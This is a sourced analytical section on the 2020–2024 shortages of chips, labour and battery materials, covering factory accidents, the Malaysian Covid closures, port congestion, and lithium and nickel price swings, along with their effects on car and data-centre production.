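In February and March 2021, a severe winter storm and a fire hit chip factories that had no spare capacity. During the storm, Texas utilities cut off power, gas and water to NXP, Infineon and Samsung factories in Austin. On 19 March, a machine caught fire at the Renesas factory in Naka, which the 2011 earthquake had also closed. The table gives the losses that NXP (2021), Infineon (2021), The Korea Times (2021) and Renesas' *UPDATE 4* (2021) reported.

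| Factory | Stopped | Recovery | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXP, Austin (two sites) | 15 February | First operations resumed by 11 March | About a month of wafers; about $100 million of revenue |
| Infineon, Austin | 15 February | Normal output expected in June | A high double-digit million sum in euros |
| Samsung, Austin | February | 90% of output by 31 March | 71,000 wafers affected; 300–400 billion won |
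| Renesas, Naka | 19 March | Restarted 17 April; full output on 24 June | About 13 billion yen a month |

NXP's staff could return to their clean rooms after twelve days, but the company lost a month of production. According to NXP's account of the restart, even a planned shutdown takes a week to prepare and two weeks to reverse. In February the company had no time to prepare. Pipes froze and burst, and workers had to cut out ruined air-handling units and remove them through the roof with a crane. They had to restart nearly 1,000 machines in each factory and check every one for particles a thousandth as wide as a human hair.

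The companies could not easily make up the lost output. A factory that normally runs at 75% of capacity can recover a month's lost output in three months by running at full capacity, but one that normally runs at 95% needs 19 months. Infineon said that it could not recover its lost production because the Austin factory was already running at full capacity, and that it would not be able to meet all its customers' needs. By the summer its stocks were at a historic low, and chips went straight from its factories into customers' products, according to BloombergQuint's *Infineon Says Shutdowns, U.S. Storms Hold Back Sales Growth*.

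The fire at Naka burned only about 5% of the first-floor clean room and 2% of the machines in the building. The second floor was undamaged, but the whole line stopped because products had to pass through both floors, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 3* (2021). About a quarter of the chips in production were ruined. Later inspections found that the fire had affected 23 machines, up from the 11 first reported, and some replacements took more than two months to arrive.

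Production returned to its old level on 24 June, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021), but the company did not expect shipments to recover until the third week of July, about four months after the fire. It had first forecast 100 days. About a third of the affected products had no alternative source. Other factories could in principle have made the rest, but demand for chips was so high that Renesas could not move them all at once.

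In April, Wei said both accidents had worsened the shortage of car chips, according to Elektroniknet's *TSMC*. Nobody appears to have separated their effect on vehicle production from that of the existing shortage. Toyota is the clearest case because it had avoided serious disruption until then. Chang reports that the Naka fire affected it despite its stockpile of chips.

Toyota's largest cuts came in September and October, when it built 400,000 fewer vehicles than planned, according to Choo (2021). By then Covid-19 had also closed chip-packaging plants in Malaysia, so the fire cannot explain all of the cuts. Even so, Toyota reduced its production forecast for the year to March 2022 by only about 3%, from 9.3 million vehicles to 9 million. Its two-to-six-month stock of chips could not last through a two-year shortage, but it let Toyota keep building cars while its competitors were closing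 plants.

### A drought that customers did not notice

There is little evidence that Taiwan's 2021 drought, its worst in more than 50 years, reduced chip output, though some accounts list it among the causes of the shortage. Making chips takes large amounts of very pure water, but TSMC brought in water by tanker from other parts of the island and said repeatedly between February and May that production was unaffected (Barrett, 2021, *Taiwan's drought is exposing just how much water chipmakers like TSMC use*).

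TSMC had an incentive to reassure its customers, but its results support what it said. It reported in its *Q2 2021 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021) that revenue rose by 2.9% in dollar terms that quarter, partly because of demand for car chips.

MSCI's *How Climate Change Affected Thirsty Chipmakers* concludes that the authorities appear to have put chipmakers' need for water before that of towns and farms. This time a government, rather than a seller, allocated the scarce supply. Taiwanese farmers and households had less water, while chip buyers around the world lost nothing.

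### From 40 days of stock to fewer than five

In September 2021, the US Commerce Department asked companies throughout the chip industry about their stocks, orders and production. It received more than 150 responses, including from nearly every major chipmaker. For the chips that buyers named as a problem, median demand was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019, and supply had not kept up. The median stock of the hardest chips to get had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' supply.

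A plant with 40 days of inventory can keep running through a supplier's three-week closure, but one with five days of inventory loses 16 days of output. A Covid-19 outbreak at one foreign factory could therefore stop an American plant that would have kept running through the same disruption in 2019.

The companies named a lack of wafer production capacity as the main bottleneck, ahead of materials and packaging. The Commerce Department cites industry figures that put factory utilisation above 90% from the second quarter of 2020 to the end of 2021. Fulthorpe and Amsrud, analysts at IHS Markit, likewise identified wafer capacity as the main problem in the first half of 2021.

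The survey is the best direct evidence on stocks during the shortage, but companies chose whether to respond. Its figures for stocks and demand cover only the chips they had trouble buying, and reported demand may include duplicate orders. The department published the results with an appeal to Congress for $52 billion to support American chip production. That gave it a reason to stress the lack of factories, although the chipmakers also said there were too few.

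### How many vehicles were lost

S&P Global Mobility estimates that the shortage reduced output by more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021, equal to about 11% of world production in 2019, and by another 3 million in 2022. The largest quarterly loss was 3.5 million vehicles, in the third quarter of 2021. The firm's analysts compared carmakers' announcements with their own estimates of what the companies had planned to build.

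Other forecasters reached similar totals for lost production in 2021. LMC Automotive estimated 9.6 million vehicles (Report, *Nearly 10M fewer cars built this year due to semiconductor shortage*, 2021), and AutoForecast Solutions estimated 10.2 million (Shanghai Metals Market, *AFS:2021 annual global car production reduction of 10.2 million vehicles*). Both put Europe's loss at about 3 million.

The agreement between these estimates gives them some support, but the firms probably relied on many of the same announcements. Nobody can observe how many cars a company would have built with enough chips. Its plans may have been too optimistic, and a company that blamed chips may also have been short of workers or other parts. Ten million vehicles is a reasonable round figure for lost production in 2021, but the estimate for 2022 is less certain. At the start of that year, AutoForecast Solutions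 expected a loss of about 770,000 vehicles. Choo (2022) reported a forecast of 5.7 million from another part of S&P Global.

Estimates of the loss in money vary even more. S&P Global's *Critical supply chains* (2021) puts the lost output of cars and parts at $182 billion for January to April 2021. S&P Global calculated this from the past relationship between delivery times and output. If about 672,000 vehicles were lost in the first quarter, $182 billion would be around $270,000 per vehicle. The estimate also covers April and includes parts, but these can't explain so high a figure, so it is a poor guide to what the chip shortage cost carmakers.

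Some carmakers even earned more by raising prices, cutting discounts and concentrating on expensive models while they had few cars to sell. Much of the harm fell on workers and car buyers. Daimler cut the hours of about 18,500 workers, and used-car prices rose by about 10% as buyers gave up on new cars.

### Which causes mattered most

The best-supported explanation for the shortage is that demand for electronics outgrew the capacity to make mature-node chips, which are made with older manufacturing processes. Carmakers had cancelled chip orders, which helps explain why they suffered first, and the number of chips each carmaker had in stock influenced when its plants stopped.

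Jaenichen and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich and Infineon, tested the effect of cancelled orders alone. They simulated a five-layer supply chain, from silicon supplier to carmaker, using actual car sales. They set the firms' forecasting behaviour so that the simulated orders matched those a real chipmaker had received. When car sales fell by more than a third, chip orders fell at least twice as far. About a year later, car sales had still not fully recovered, but chip orders had risen to 1.4 times their earlier level. The chipmaker could not expand fast enough, and a shortage followed.

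If the carmaker and its tier-1 and tier-2 suppliers took twice as long to adjust their forecasts, the tier-2 supplier's backlog disappeared and the tier-1 supplier's fell by more than half. This result follows from the long production times and is consistent with earlier research on the bullwhip effect, though a chipmaker might be expected to favor the conclusion that its customers overreacted.

The simulated shortage lasted only from the end of December 2020 to the second quarter of 2021, but the real one continued through 2022. Probably a large part of the difference is that the model doesn't include laptops and phones competing for chips. Chang reports that phone makers and their suppliers also ran short, receiving 80% of the key components they requested in the second quarter of 2021, and that some received only 70% in the third. Cancelled car orders do not explain the phone makers' shortage.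 In 2020, TSMC's revenue had grown by 23% from phone chips and by 39% from high-performance computing.

Ramani and colleagues combined the two sources of demand in a planning model. They first sorted the causes mentioned in 209 news articles from June 2019 to June 2021 into six themes:

- the pandemic itself
- accidents and transport delays
- the complexity of car supply chains
- chipmakers' shift to more profitable products
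- the recovery in car sales
- trade conflict between the United States and China

The articles help establish the sequence of events, but they cannot be used to rank the shortage's causes because they record what journalists wrote about. They also end before the worst quarter for car production.

In the model, a single planner divides 50,000 chips a month among three industries to earn the highest total profit. Carmakers need 15,000, other industries 10,000 and electronics companies 16,000, so at first there are enough for everyone. Demand from electronics companies then climbs to 37,000, which raises total demand to 62,000. Car chips bring in the least revenue per unit, so the planner would supply the other two industries first and have only 3,000 left for carmakers.

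In this model, a shortage appears because capacity is too small, even though the planner knows future demand and nobody panics, hides information or places duplicate orders. When carmakers switch to more profitable models and pay more for chips, their backlog shrinks but other industries' backlogs grow. Adding chip capacity clears the backlogs. The numbers are illustrative, so the model shows that a shift in demand is enough to cause a shortage, but it can't be used to estimate how much of the real shortage such a shift caused.

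The Commerce Department's figures do not fit well with the common criticism that just-in-time production was to blame. Before the shortage, the median buyer held 40 days' supply of the chips that later ran short, more than just-in-time production would imply. That supply was down to five days in 2021, mostly because of the shortage. Larger stocks would have helped individual carmakers, as they helped Toyota, but they would not have produced more chips.

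Double ordering is harder to measure because buyers do not report it. Ramani and colleagues quote a newspaper report that chip buyers had booked twice to secure supplies, partly because of American trade restrictions on Chinese companies. The Chinese phone maker Huawei had begun stockpiling chips in 2019 for the same reason. In April 2021, Wei blamed geopolitical tensions for customers' rush to stockpile, according to the South China Morning Post. Extra orders lengthened the queue and misled chipmakers about how much capacity they needed. The later surplus of some chips suggests that these orders were substantial. They could not have started the shortage by themselves, since buyers have reason to order twice only when they already expect to go short.

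Low investment in mature-node factories best explains why the shortage lasted so long. Makers of older chips were already having trouble getting equipment before 2020, according to the Commerce Department, and most new spending during the shortage went to advanced processes. Each chipmaker had little reason to build a mature-node factory that would take years to pay off when customers could cancel orders at short notice. In July 2023, when car production had largely recovered, S&P Global Mobility warned that the industry still lacked enough mature-node capacity.

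## 2020–2023: how missing workers became missing parts

Carmakers lost more production in the third quarter of 2021 than in any other quarter of the chip shortage. That summer, Covid-19 spread through factories in Malaysia, which does about 13% of the world's chip testing and packaging, according to a Bloomberg investigation in the Taipei Times (2021). Packaging plants are more exposed to an epidemic than foundries. The analysts Fulthorpe and Amsrud pointed out at the time that wafer production is mostly automated, while packaging needs many people on the factory floor.

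### From a positive test to a stopped assembly line

Malaysia began a national lockdown on 1 June 2021. The chip industry's trade association had lobbied for an exemption, and the government let chip factories stay open with 60% of their staff. This was the same cut in staff as at the cabinet plant's packaging firm in the earlier example. *This Southeast Asian country's COVID surge may worsen the car chip shortage* (Wu, Lee and Ngui, 2021) describes unofficial guidelines that also required factories to close completely for up to two weeks if more than three workers caught the virus.

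The worst outbreak hit a plant in Muar with about 4,200 workers, owned by STMicroelectronics. The French-Italian chipmaker supplies Bosch and Continental, two of the largest direct suppliers to carmakers. In late July, its chief executive told analysts that the company had reopened the plant after an 11-day suspension. The trade ministry then ordered a full shutdown from 29 July to 4 August. *ST Microelectronics Malaysia*, an appeal by the global union federation IndustriALL, describes the earlier closures as partial.

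Bosch's vice-president in China warned that the Muar outbreak would sharply reduce supplies of chips used in stability control and other vehicle systems for the rest of August. About three weeks after the full shutdown began, Ford said it would pause production of its F-150 pickup at one American plant because of a chip-related shortage caused by the pandemic in Malaysia. Nissan stopped its Tennessee plant for two weeks that month because of an outbreak at a Malaysian chip plant, according to Just Auto. The timing fits the closures at Muar, but Infineon and other companies also closed Malaysian plants that summer.

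Low stocks help explain why the shortage spread so fast. In 2019, the median buyer's stocks of the scarcest chips would have outlasted an 11-day closure, but they had since fallen to less than five days' supply.

Some of the damage did not spread along the supply chain. Unisem, a Malaysian chip-packaging company, expected a two-week closure of its Ipoh plant in July to reduce its annual output by about 2%, according to The Star's *Unisem's Ipoh plant impacted by EMCO closure* (2021). When Ipoh closed again in September, Unisem planned to make up for lost production at its plant in Chengdu, China, though one important customer still faced delays, according to The Star's *Chengdu ops to offset Unisem's Ipoh plant shutdown* (2021). A Malaysian analyst quoted by Wu and colleagues said companies had built up emergency stocks because the lockdown was the country's third major one.

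Car plants had been closing for lack of chips since the beginning of the year, so Malaysia's outbreak cannot have started the shortage. It did start a new round of stoppages, which probably would not have happened without both the worker absences and the empty chip inventories. The number of vehicles lost to the outbreak is harder to estimate. Toyota cut its planned worldwide production for September by 40%, but it blamed suppliers across South-East Asia, including makers of parts other than chips.

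A clearer example comes from early 2020, before chips were scarce. China closed most factories in Wuhan from 23 January, and by early March Honda was building fewer cars in Japan because it lacked Chinese parts, according to *The propagation of economic impacts through supply chains*. The cascade started with the closure of workplaces rather than a shortage of people willing to work in Wuhan's factories.

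### A model of who could work and what ran out

Britain's first lockdown shows how far such losses can spread through a whole economy. To forecast its effects, Pichler and his co-authors first estimated how many people in each industry could not work. They treated working from home and having an essential job as independent chances:

share unable to work = (1 − share able to work from home) × (1 − share in essential jobs)

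If 30% of an industry's staff can work from home and 20% of its jobs are essential, the industry loses 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, of its labour. The actual estimates ranged from zero in health care to 85% in forestry, and were 58% in basic metals and 61% in hotels and restaurants.

Pichler and colleagues had no British list of essential industries in time for their forecast, so they used Italy's, which was stricter. Britain ordered few industries to close, and its rules, taken literally, would have removed only about 3% of labour on average. But many firms, including nearly all car plants, closed anyway, which made the Italian list a better fit. The researchers acknowledge that their forecast was accurate partly by luck.

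In the survey of essential inputs, IHS Markit analysts rated each industry's inputs as essential, important or neither, assuming that the industry had no stock of them. Of more than 3,000 ratings, 477 (about 15%) were essential and another 365 were important. Electricity and gas were essential to almost 60% of industries. Vehicle manufacturing had 14 essential inputs, among the most of any industry. In the revised model, running out of an important input halves production instead of stopping it. Most industries had only one analyst, so one person's judgement could decide whether a shortage spread.

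Stocks determine when these limits take effect. The researchers estimated each industry's days of cover by dividing its stocks by its annual turnover and multiplying by 365. Suppose a factory holds 30 days' supply of basic metals. If its supplier loses 58% of its labour and delivers 42% of the usual amount, the stock lasts 30 ÷ 0.58, or about 52 days. The simulated lockdown ran for 51 days, from 23 March to 13 May 2020, so this factory would just get through it. With 15 days' supply, it would run short after about 26 days.

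The full model behaves similarly. When Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues halved every industry's stocks in *Forecasting the propagation of pandemic shocks with a dynamic input-output model* (2022), the indirect losses grew to about the size of the direct ones. Even this test probably understates the danger from shortages of small parts, because each industry in the model holds the same number of days' supply of every input, whereas a real factory may have a month's steel and two days' chips.

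The May 2020 forecast of GDP was within a percentage point of the official estimate. The table compares the revised model with measured output in each month of that quarter, relative to the end of 2019.

| Month in 2020 | Measured change in output | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| April | −27.4% | −25.3% |
| May | −25.2% | −26.9% |
| June | −17.8% | −16.8% |

The model did much worse on vehicle manufacturing, predicting about 63% of normal output for the quarter when the actual figure was just over 20%. The researchers attribute the error to the voluntary closures and the missing imports that the model leaves out.

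When the researchers treated every input as essential, output in the revised model fell by as much as 60%, more than twice the largest measured fall. When they instead let any input replace any other, output dropped at the start of the lockdown and then stayed flat, and the model underestimated the recession by several percentage points.

Those few percentage points are a rough estimate of how much missing inputs deepened Britain's recession. The total indirect effect was larger, since missing workers alone would have cut output by 17% and output in the model fell by almost 27%. Part of that difference came from customers buying less.

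The survey-based version can still exaggerate losses. In its simulations, removing 80% of the labour from the industry that repairs and installs machinery, which makes up less than half a percent of the economy, halved national output within a month. The same cut in an industry about eight times as large, which includes recreation and personal services, reduced output by only 6%. Losing repair workers would hurt real factories, but they would postpone maintenance or use their own staff.

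In some simulations, sending people back to work in a few industries reduced total output, because the reopened firms competed for inputs from industries that were still closed and left less for other firms. Packaging workers who returned to work in Malaysia could likewise produce more chips only as long as foundries had wafers to send them.

### Parts that existed but did not arrive

Goods that had already been made sat on ships outside the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. About ten container ships were waiting at anchor in the late spring and early summer of 2021, and 60 to 80 after traffic surged in August, according to *Case Study 1* from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body. PBS NewsHour reported that some ships waited two months for a berth.

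A delay of this kind interrupts a factory's supply once, whereas a packaging firm with 60% of its staff falls further behind every day. Suppose the cabinet plant imports its 2,000 battery modules a day by sea, and the journey lengthens from 30 days to 50. An extra 40,000 modules, or 20 days' supply, are then at sea. With five days of stock, the plant loses 15 days of production. After that, modules arrive at the normal rate again, although each is 20 days late. When the port clears, the 40,000 delayed modules arrive on top of the usual deliveries.

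The two ports' traffic casts doubt on the common explanation that a lack of dockers, drivers and warehouse workers started the queue. The ports handled the equivalent of fewer than 1 million twenty-foot containers in March 2020 and 1.8 million in March 2021, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *West Coast Port Congestion Driven By Cumulative Supply Chain Collapse*. The association represents port employers, who would rather blame a surge in cargo than their own staffing. But workers at Los Angeles did move a record number of containers for a port in the Western Hemisphere, and imports had grown even faster.

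Labour problems then helped keep the queue long. Warehouses often lacked staff to unload arriving trucks, so drivers waited. In a hypothetical example, a driver with a ten-hour shift can make four round trips of two and a half hours each. If waiting adds two and a half hours to each trip, the driver can make only two. A company with 100 drivers then moves 200 containers a day instead of 400, and may well report a driver shortage even though nobody has quit.

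Claims of a driver shortage predate the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). Port drivers often earn a fixed amount per trip, so the driver in this example would also lose half a day's pay. Time spent waiting at warehouses is also largely unpaid and counts towards the daily limit on driving hours. Long queues give drivers a reason to quit, which can turn an apparent shortage into a real one.

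Equipment was scarce as well. A container stuck outside a full warehouse ties up a chassis, the wheeled frame on which trucks carry it, so the next driver may have no chassis to use. One port driver told Cronkite News that the shortage was of chassis rather than drivers. His experience may not represent the whole port, but hiring more drivers would not have helped at a terminal where drivers were already waiting for chassis.

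### Arizona: a factory without installers

TSMC began building a factory in Arizona in April 2021 and planned to start production in late 2024. In July 2023, its chairman, Mark Liu, told analysts that production would be delayed until 2025 because too few workers had the specialised skills to install equipment in a chip factory, according to Fierce Sensors' *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*.

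TSMC was short of workers for one stage of construction, in which crews move delicate machines into a clean room and connect them. It had little trouble hiring in general and had already hired more than 900 workers for the site, according to Manufacturing Dive. But those workers were hired to operate the factory and could not replace the installers, whose work is as essential to a new factory as a control chip is to a cabinet.

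The evidence that a lack of skilled installers caused the delay comes almost entirely from TSMC, which had reason to blame the local workforce before its own planning. Liu himself called the original schedule aggressive. But TSMC also paid to send experienced technicians from Taiwan, more than 500 of them according to a Nikkei Asia report cited by Quartz, and it would be unlikely to take on that expense if the shortage were only an excuse. The shortage was probably a real cause of the delay, though the company's account does not show how many months it added.

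The delay postponed extra capacity, but it did not stop any customer's assembly line because the factory had not yet made anything for sale. An earlier opening would not have helped carmakers much either, because the factory was designed for advanced chips and carmakers mostly lacked mature-node ones. Data centres later had a similar problem with electricians.

### Different absences, different remedies

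The available figures suggest that legal limits kept more people away from work at Muar than illness did. The 60% cap excluded up to 1,700 of the plant's 4,200 workers. At the time of IndustriALL's appeal, just over 100 were infected and about 600 were in quarantine. This doesn't mean Malaysia should have dropped the cap, because at least 20 workers at the plant died, about one in 210, compared with one in 1,100 people nationally. A worker there told Bloomberg that the company had at first checked temperatures at the entrance instead of testing for the virus. Politicians and campaigners had asked for a 14-day closure. An early closure might have saved lives and disrupted chip supplies little more than the later closures did.

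Vaccination reduced the risk of illness and also lifted the cap on staffing, since factories could bring back their full workforce once more than 80% of it was fully vaccinated. In October 2021, 98% of Unisem's staff were vaccinated, but the company still ran at 80% of capacity to avoid a mass infection that could close the whole plant, according to Asia Financial. Higher wages would not have helped these plants, because the workers already had jobs there but could not go in.

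At the ports, pay mattered more. If warehouses had to pay drivers for waiting, they would have a reason to unload trucks faster, and drivers would have a reason to stay. Training more drivers without paying them to wait would mostly lengthen the queue. Warehouse work had also been stressful and poorly paid before the pandemic, so some employers who reported a labour shortage may have lacked only people willing to work on those terms.

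Arizona needed to train workers, which is the slowest way to fix a shortage. Higher pay can attract an installer from another building site, but if few people in the country know how to do the job, that only moves the shortage to the other site. TSMC brought technicians from Taiwan, who did some of the work and trained local workers to do the rest. A company can do this only if it already has skilled workers elsewhere, and the factories in Taiwan have to manage without those technicians while they are away.

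## 2020–2024: the battery shortage and the surplus that followed

Battery makers had spare factory capacity when demand took off in 2021. The International Energy Agency (IEA) calculated in *Global Supply Chains of EV Batteries* (2022) that they used only 43% of their rated capacity that year, while chip factories were running at over 90%. The shortage was several layers upstream, where lithium, nickel and cobalt became scarce and expensive. The price of lithium carbonate in China rose about eightfold between the end of 2020 and the end of 2022, then fell almost back to its starting level by the end of 2024.

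### From a mine to a battery pack

Lithium comes from hard rock, mainly in Australia, or from brine, mainly in South America. Refineries turn it into lithium carbonate or lithium hydroxide, and turn nickel and cobalt into other salts. Chemical plants use these to make the cathode material, which largely determines how much energy a battery can hold. Other plants make the anode material, which is mostly graphite.

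A cell factory coats the two materials onto metal foil and stacks them with a thin separator in between. The cell maker or the carmaker then assembles the cells into a pack with sensors and control electronics. The electronics contain chips, so a chip shortage may prevent a company from finishing a pack even if it has all the lithium it needs.

The layers take very different lengths of time to build. The table gives the IEA's ranges and examples.

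| Layer | Time until production starts |
|---|---|
| Mine | 4 to more than 20 years after the discovery of a usable deposit |
| Cathode plant | Under 2 years in China; about 4 years for Umicore's plant in Poland |
| Cell factory | Under 1 year for CATL in China; 4 years for Northvolt in Sweden |
| Electric car plant | About 1 year for Tesla in Shanghai |

Refineries are chemical plants too, so they probably take about as long to build as cathode plants. Mining is clearly the slowest layer, although the comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between mines and factories. It includes years of studies and permits for mines, but counts factories only from their announcement or the start of construction.

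New sites also take years to reach full output, often around ten for a mine and three to six for a cell factory. The 43% figure counts factories that could not yet run at full speed, so it overstates how much capacity was idle. The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) adds that even experienced battery makers are slower in regions with few specialised workers and equipment makers, as TSMC was in Arizona.

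Long building times also make forecasting errors more expensive. If companies expect battery demand to grow by 30% a year, a cell maker that needs two years to build a factory has to plan for a market 1.7 times its present size, while a mining company that needs six years to open a mine has to plan for one 4.8 times as large. If demand grows by only 20% a year, the market will be 15% smaller than the cell maker planned for and 38% smaller than the mining company planned for.

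### Why there were too few mines

Mining companies had recently overestimated demand. Lithium and cobalt prices surged in 2017 because investors expected rapid growth in battery demand, then collapsed in 2018. According to *Lithium*, a yearly data sheet from the US Geological Survey (USGS), world lithium consumption still grew by 18% in 2019 (Jaskula, 2020). This was less than the industry had expected, because China cut its subsidies for electric vehicles and buyers ran down their stocks. The spot price of lithium carbonate in China fell from about $11,600 a tonne to $7,300 during the year.

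Companies responded by producing and building less. Galaxy Resources cut output at its most important mine by about 40% in 2019, and other Australian producers made cuts too. In refining, Tianqi Lithium kept a new lithium hydroxide plant in Western Australia on hold in 2020, and Albemarle postponed the opening of another until late 2021, according to the trade publication Mining Technology.

These decisions were reasonable at 2019 prices. Even in 2021, the IEA expected a near-term surplus of lithium raw material. But demand for electric vehicle batteries more than doubled that year, to 340 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Cell makers could meet this demand because they had built capacity early, but mining companies had spent three years cutting back.

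### What happened to prices

Lithium carbonate cost an average of $8,150 a tonne in China in December 2020 and $39,250 a year later, according to the USGS. By November 2022 it cost about $67,000 (Jaskula, 2023, *Lithium*). Between the start of 2021 and May 2022, cobalt prices more than doubled and nickel prices almost doubled.

Battery packs also became more expensive. The research firm BloombergNEF, in *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Rise for First Time* (2022), put the average at $151 per kilowatt-hour (kWh), up 7% after inflation and the first increase since the firm began tracking prices in 2010. The IEA put the rise at nearly 10%.

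The next table combines BloombergNEF's pack prices with USGS estimates from the 2023 data sheet and Jaskula's *Lithium* (2025, 2026). The later pack prices come from Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). Lithium quantities are in tonnes of the metal and exclude American production. The 2021 pack price is in 2022 dollars.

| Year | Lithium mined | Lithium consumed | Lithium carbonate, per tonne | Battery packs, per kWh |
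|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 107,000 | 95,000 | $14,200 | $141 |
| 2022 | 130,000 | 134,000 | $71,100 | $151 |
| 2023 | 204,000 | 170,000 | $41,300 | $139 |
| 2024 | 222,000 | 220,000 | $14,000 | $115 |

The shortfall in 2022 was only 3% of consumption, and there was none in 2021. Prices probably rose so far anyway partly because companies in a growing industry have to build up their stocks as well as meet current demand. If companies hold 60 days' supply (an assumed figure), the growth in consumption from 2021 to 2022 would require them to add about 6,400 tonnes to their stocks, which is more than the measured shortfall of 4,000 tonnes.

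The gaps between production and consumption are only a rough guide. The USGS first estimated 2024 production at 240,000 tonnes and later lowered that estimate by 18,000 tonnes, which is more than the gap in three of the four years.

### Why packs rose by only 7%

The lithium price in the table rose fivefold in a year when packs became only $10 per kWh more expensive. A rough calculation from the IEA's figures for 2021 suggests that the rise should have added about $34 per kWh. Electric vehicle batteries used 47% of about 80,000 tonnes of lithium that year, or 37,600 tonnes, for 340 GWh of capacity. That is 0.11 kg of lithium per kWh, equivalent to about 0.59 kg of lithium carbonate, which cost about $8 at the 2021 price and about $42 at the 2022 price.

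Timing explains part of the difference. Carmakers increasingly bought batteries under contracts that follow metal prices with a delay, so they did not feel the sharp rise of late 2021 until early 2022. Some buyers also paid less than the market price under older supply contracts. BloombergNEF also attributes the difference to battery makers using less cobalt and to more of them switching to cheaper cathodes.

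The main alternative was lithium iron phosphate (LFP), which contains neither nickel nor cobalt. Its share of electric vehicle batteries rose from 7% in 2020 to 15% in 2021, and almost half of the cars Tesla made in the first quarter of 2022 used it. In 2022, LFP cells cost on average 20% less than cells with nickel manganese cobalt (NMC) cathodes.

An LFP cell typically stores 65–75% as much energy per kilogram as a high-nickel cell, so a carmaker that switches to LFP has to accept a heavier battery or a shorter range. Manufacturers had begun to reduce this disadvantage by building packs without modules, which saves weight. LFP production was also mostly limited to China, partly because Chinese companies paid no licence fees on LFP patents as long as they used the batteries in China. The patents were due to expire in 2022.

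High metal prices encouraged the shift to LFP batteries, as did other factors, including the end of Chinese subsidies that favoured high-nickel batteries. LFP's share kept growing after metal prices fell and reached over 55% in 2025, which suggests that cost and better design mattered more in the long run than the price spike.

LFP did not reduce the industry's dependence on lithium. Prices of LFP packs rose by 27% in 2022, far more than the average, because they contain few expensive materials other than lithium. The only commercial alternative without lithium, the sodium-ion battery that CATL introduced in 2021, was not yet available on a large scale. The elasticity of substitution, the measure also used for German gas, was well above zero for nickel but close to zero for lithium.

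### The nickel crisis in London

In March 2022, the price of nickel briefly reached $100,000 a tonne, compared with an average of $18,500 in 2021, and the London Metal Exchange suspended trading in the metal. The IEA attributes most of the extreme rise to a short squeeze, and links it to speculation by the founder of Tsingshan, a large Chinese steel producer. The rise also followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia produced about 20% of the world's high-purity nickel, the kind that batteries need.

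A trader who sells short promises to deliver metal later and hopes to buy it more cheaply before then. If the price rises instead, the trader has to buy at a loss, which pushes the price up further. Someone who sold 1,000 tonnes at $18,500 a tonne and bought them back at $100,000 a tonne would have lost $81.5 million. Several traders in this position can drive up the price even if every mine is working normally.

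When trading resumed, nickel settled at around $33,000 a tonne. A common high-nickel battery contains roughly 0.75 kg of nickel per kWh, almost seven times its lithium content by weight, so an increase of $14,500 a tonne would add about $11 per kWh to its cost. That was a heavy burden for carmakers, but they had little influence on the nickel market because electric vehicles accounted for only 7% of demand in 2021. Most of the metal went into stainless steel.

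### Expensive batteries, missing chips

Carmakers that ran short of chips often had to stop production, but when cheap lithium ran short they could usually pay more for it. Electric car registrations rose by 120% in 2021, while the chip shortage kept the car industry from building nearly 10 million vehicles. BloombergNEF expected battery demand to almost double again in 2022, to 603 GWh. Such growth would hardly have been possible if lithium shortages had been stopping cell factories across the industry.

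Some carmakers and storage developers probably waited for cells, but nobody appears to have counted the delays. A lack of chips caused the known stoppages at Ford, General Motors and Nissan. BloombergNEF warned mainly that expensive batteries would make storage projects less profitable. Lower profits might lead a developer to postpone a project even if it could buy every cell it needed.

Lithium carbonate is also a commodity, like the gas that Germany replaced, so a battery maker can buy it from any of several refiners that meet its purity standard.

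The cost of lithium also gave buyers a strong reason to use less. The average battery in a fully electric car held 55 kWh in 2021. By the calculation above, its lithium cost about $460 at 2021 prices and $2,300 at 2022 prices. The carmaker could respond by raising the car's price, fitting a smaller battery or changing the chemistry. A carmaker missing a chip that costs a few dollars has less choice. Even at ten times the price, the chip would hardly change the cost of the car, so every buyer still wants it and some have to go without.

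Spare capacity also helped, because cell makers could increase production whenever they found materials. Chipmakers had no idle machines, even when they had plenty of silicon.

A lithium shortage can still do harm. High prices can only divide the available lithium among buyers, and a sudden halt at several large mines would leave the industry with too little at any price. In 2021 and 2022, by contrast, supply was growing, but more slowly than buyers wanted.

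### Backup power for data centres

Data centres had a shortage more like the one in chips. During a power cut, batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) provide power for the short time before diesel generators start. Some of these batteries are lead-acid, like the starter battery in a petrol car, and contain no lithium, nickel or cobalt. Others are lithium-ion and need cells from the same limited supply as electric cars, as the battery units in AI server racks did later.

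In a 2022 survey by the Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centres, one in five operators reported major delays or disruption to purchases over the previous 18 months (Bizo, 2023, *Geopolitics deepens supply chain worries*). Cooling units, UPS systems, generators and switchgear (the equipment that connects and disconnects circuits) caused the most trouble. Bizo notes that even lead-acid batteries, which are often made fairly close to customers, depend on world markets for their price and availability.

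A generator has hundreds of parts from at least a dozen countries. Bizo reports that shortages of seemingly ordinary parts, such as voltage regulators, air filters, valves and battery terminals, could cause major delays. Shortages of specialist chips delayed some UPS systems and switchgear.

Complicated machines are especially exposed to late parts. Suppose a generator has 300 different parts, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of arriving on time. All 300 then arrive on time in 74% of cases (0.999^300). If the chance for each part falls to 99%, that figure drops to 5%. The effect is less extreme in practice because parts are often late for the same reason, but slightly lower reliability across many suppliers can still delay most generators.

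Large operators seemed to suffer more than small ones, despite their buying power. About 40% of respondents were looking for additional suppliers, and a similar number were increasing their stocks of parts. More than half saw some improvement in the second half of 2022.

The survey shows that delays were common, but operators judged for themselves what counted as major. It does not measure how many generators waited for a valve or for how long. A late generator may postpone the opening of a new data centre without interrupting services at existing ones.

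### From shortage to surplus

High prices eventually led to more lithium production, as they usually do. Companies drilled three times as many exploration holes for lithium in 2021 as in 2020, but exploration takes years to lead to a working mine. The early increases came mainly from established producers, many of which were expanding by 2022. Output outside the United States rose from about 130,000 tonnes in 2022 to 204,000 in 2023, 34,000 more than the world consumed.

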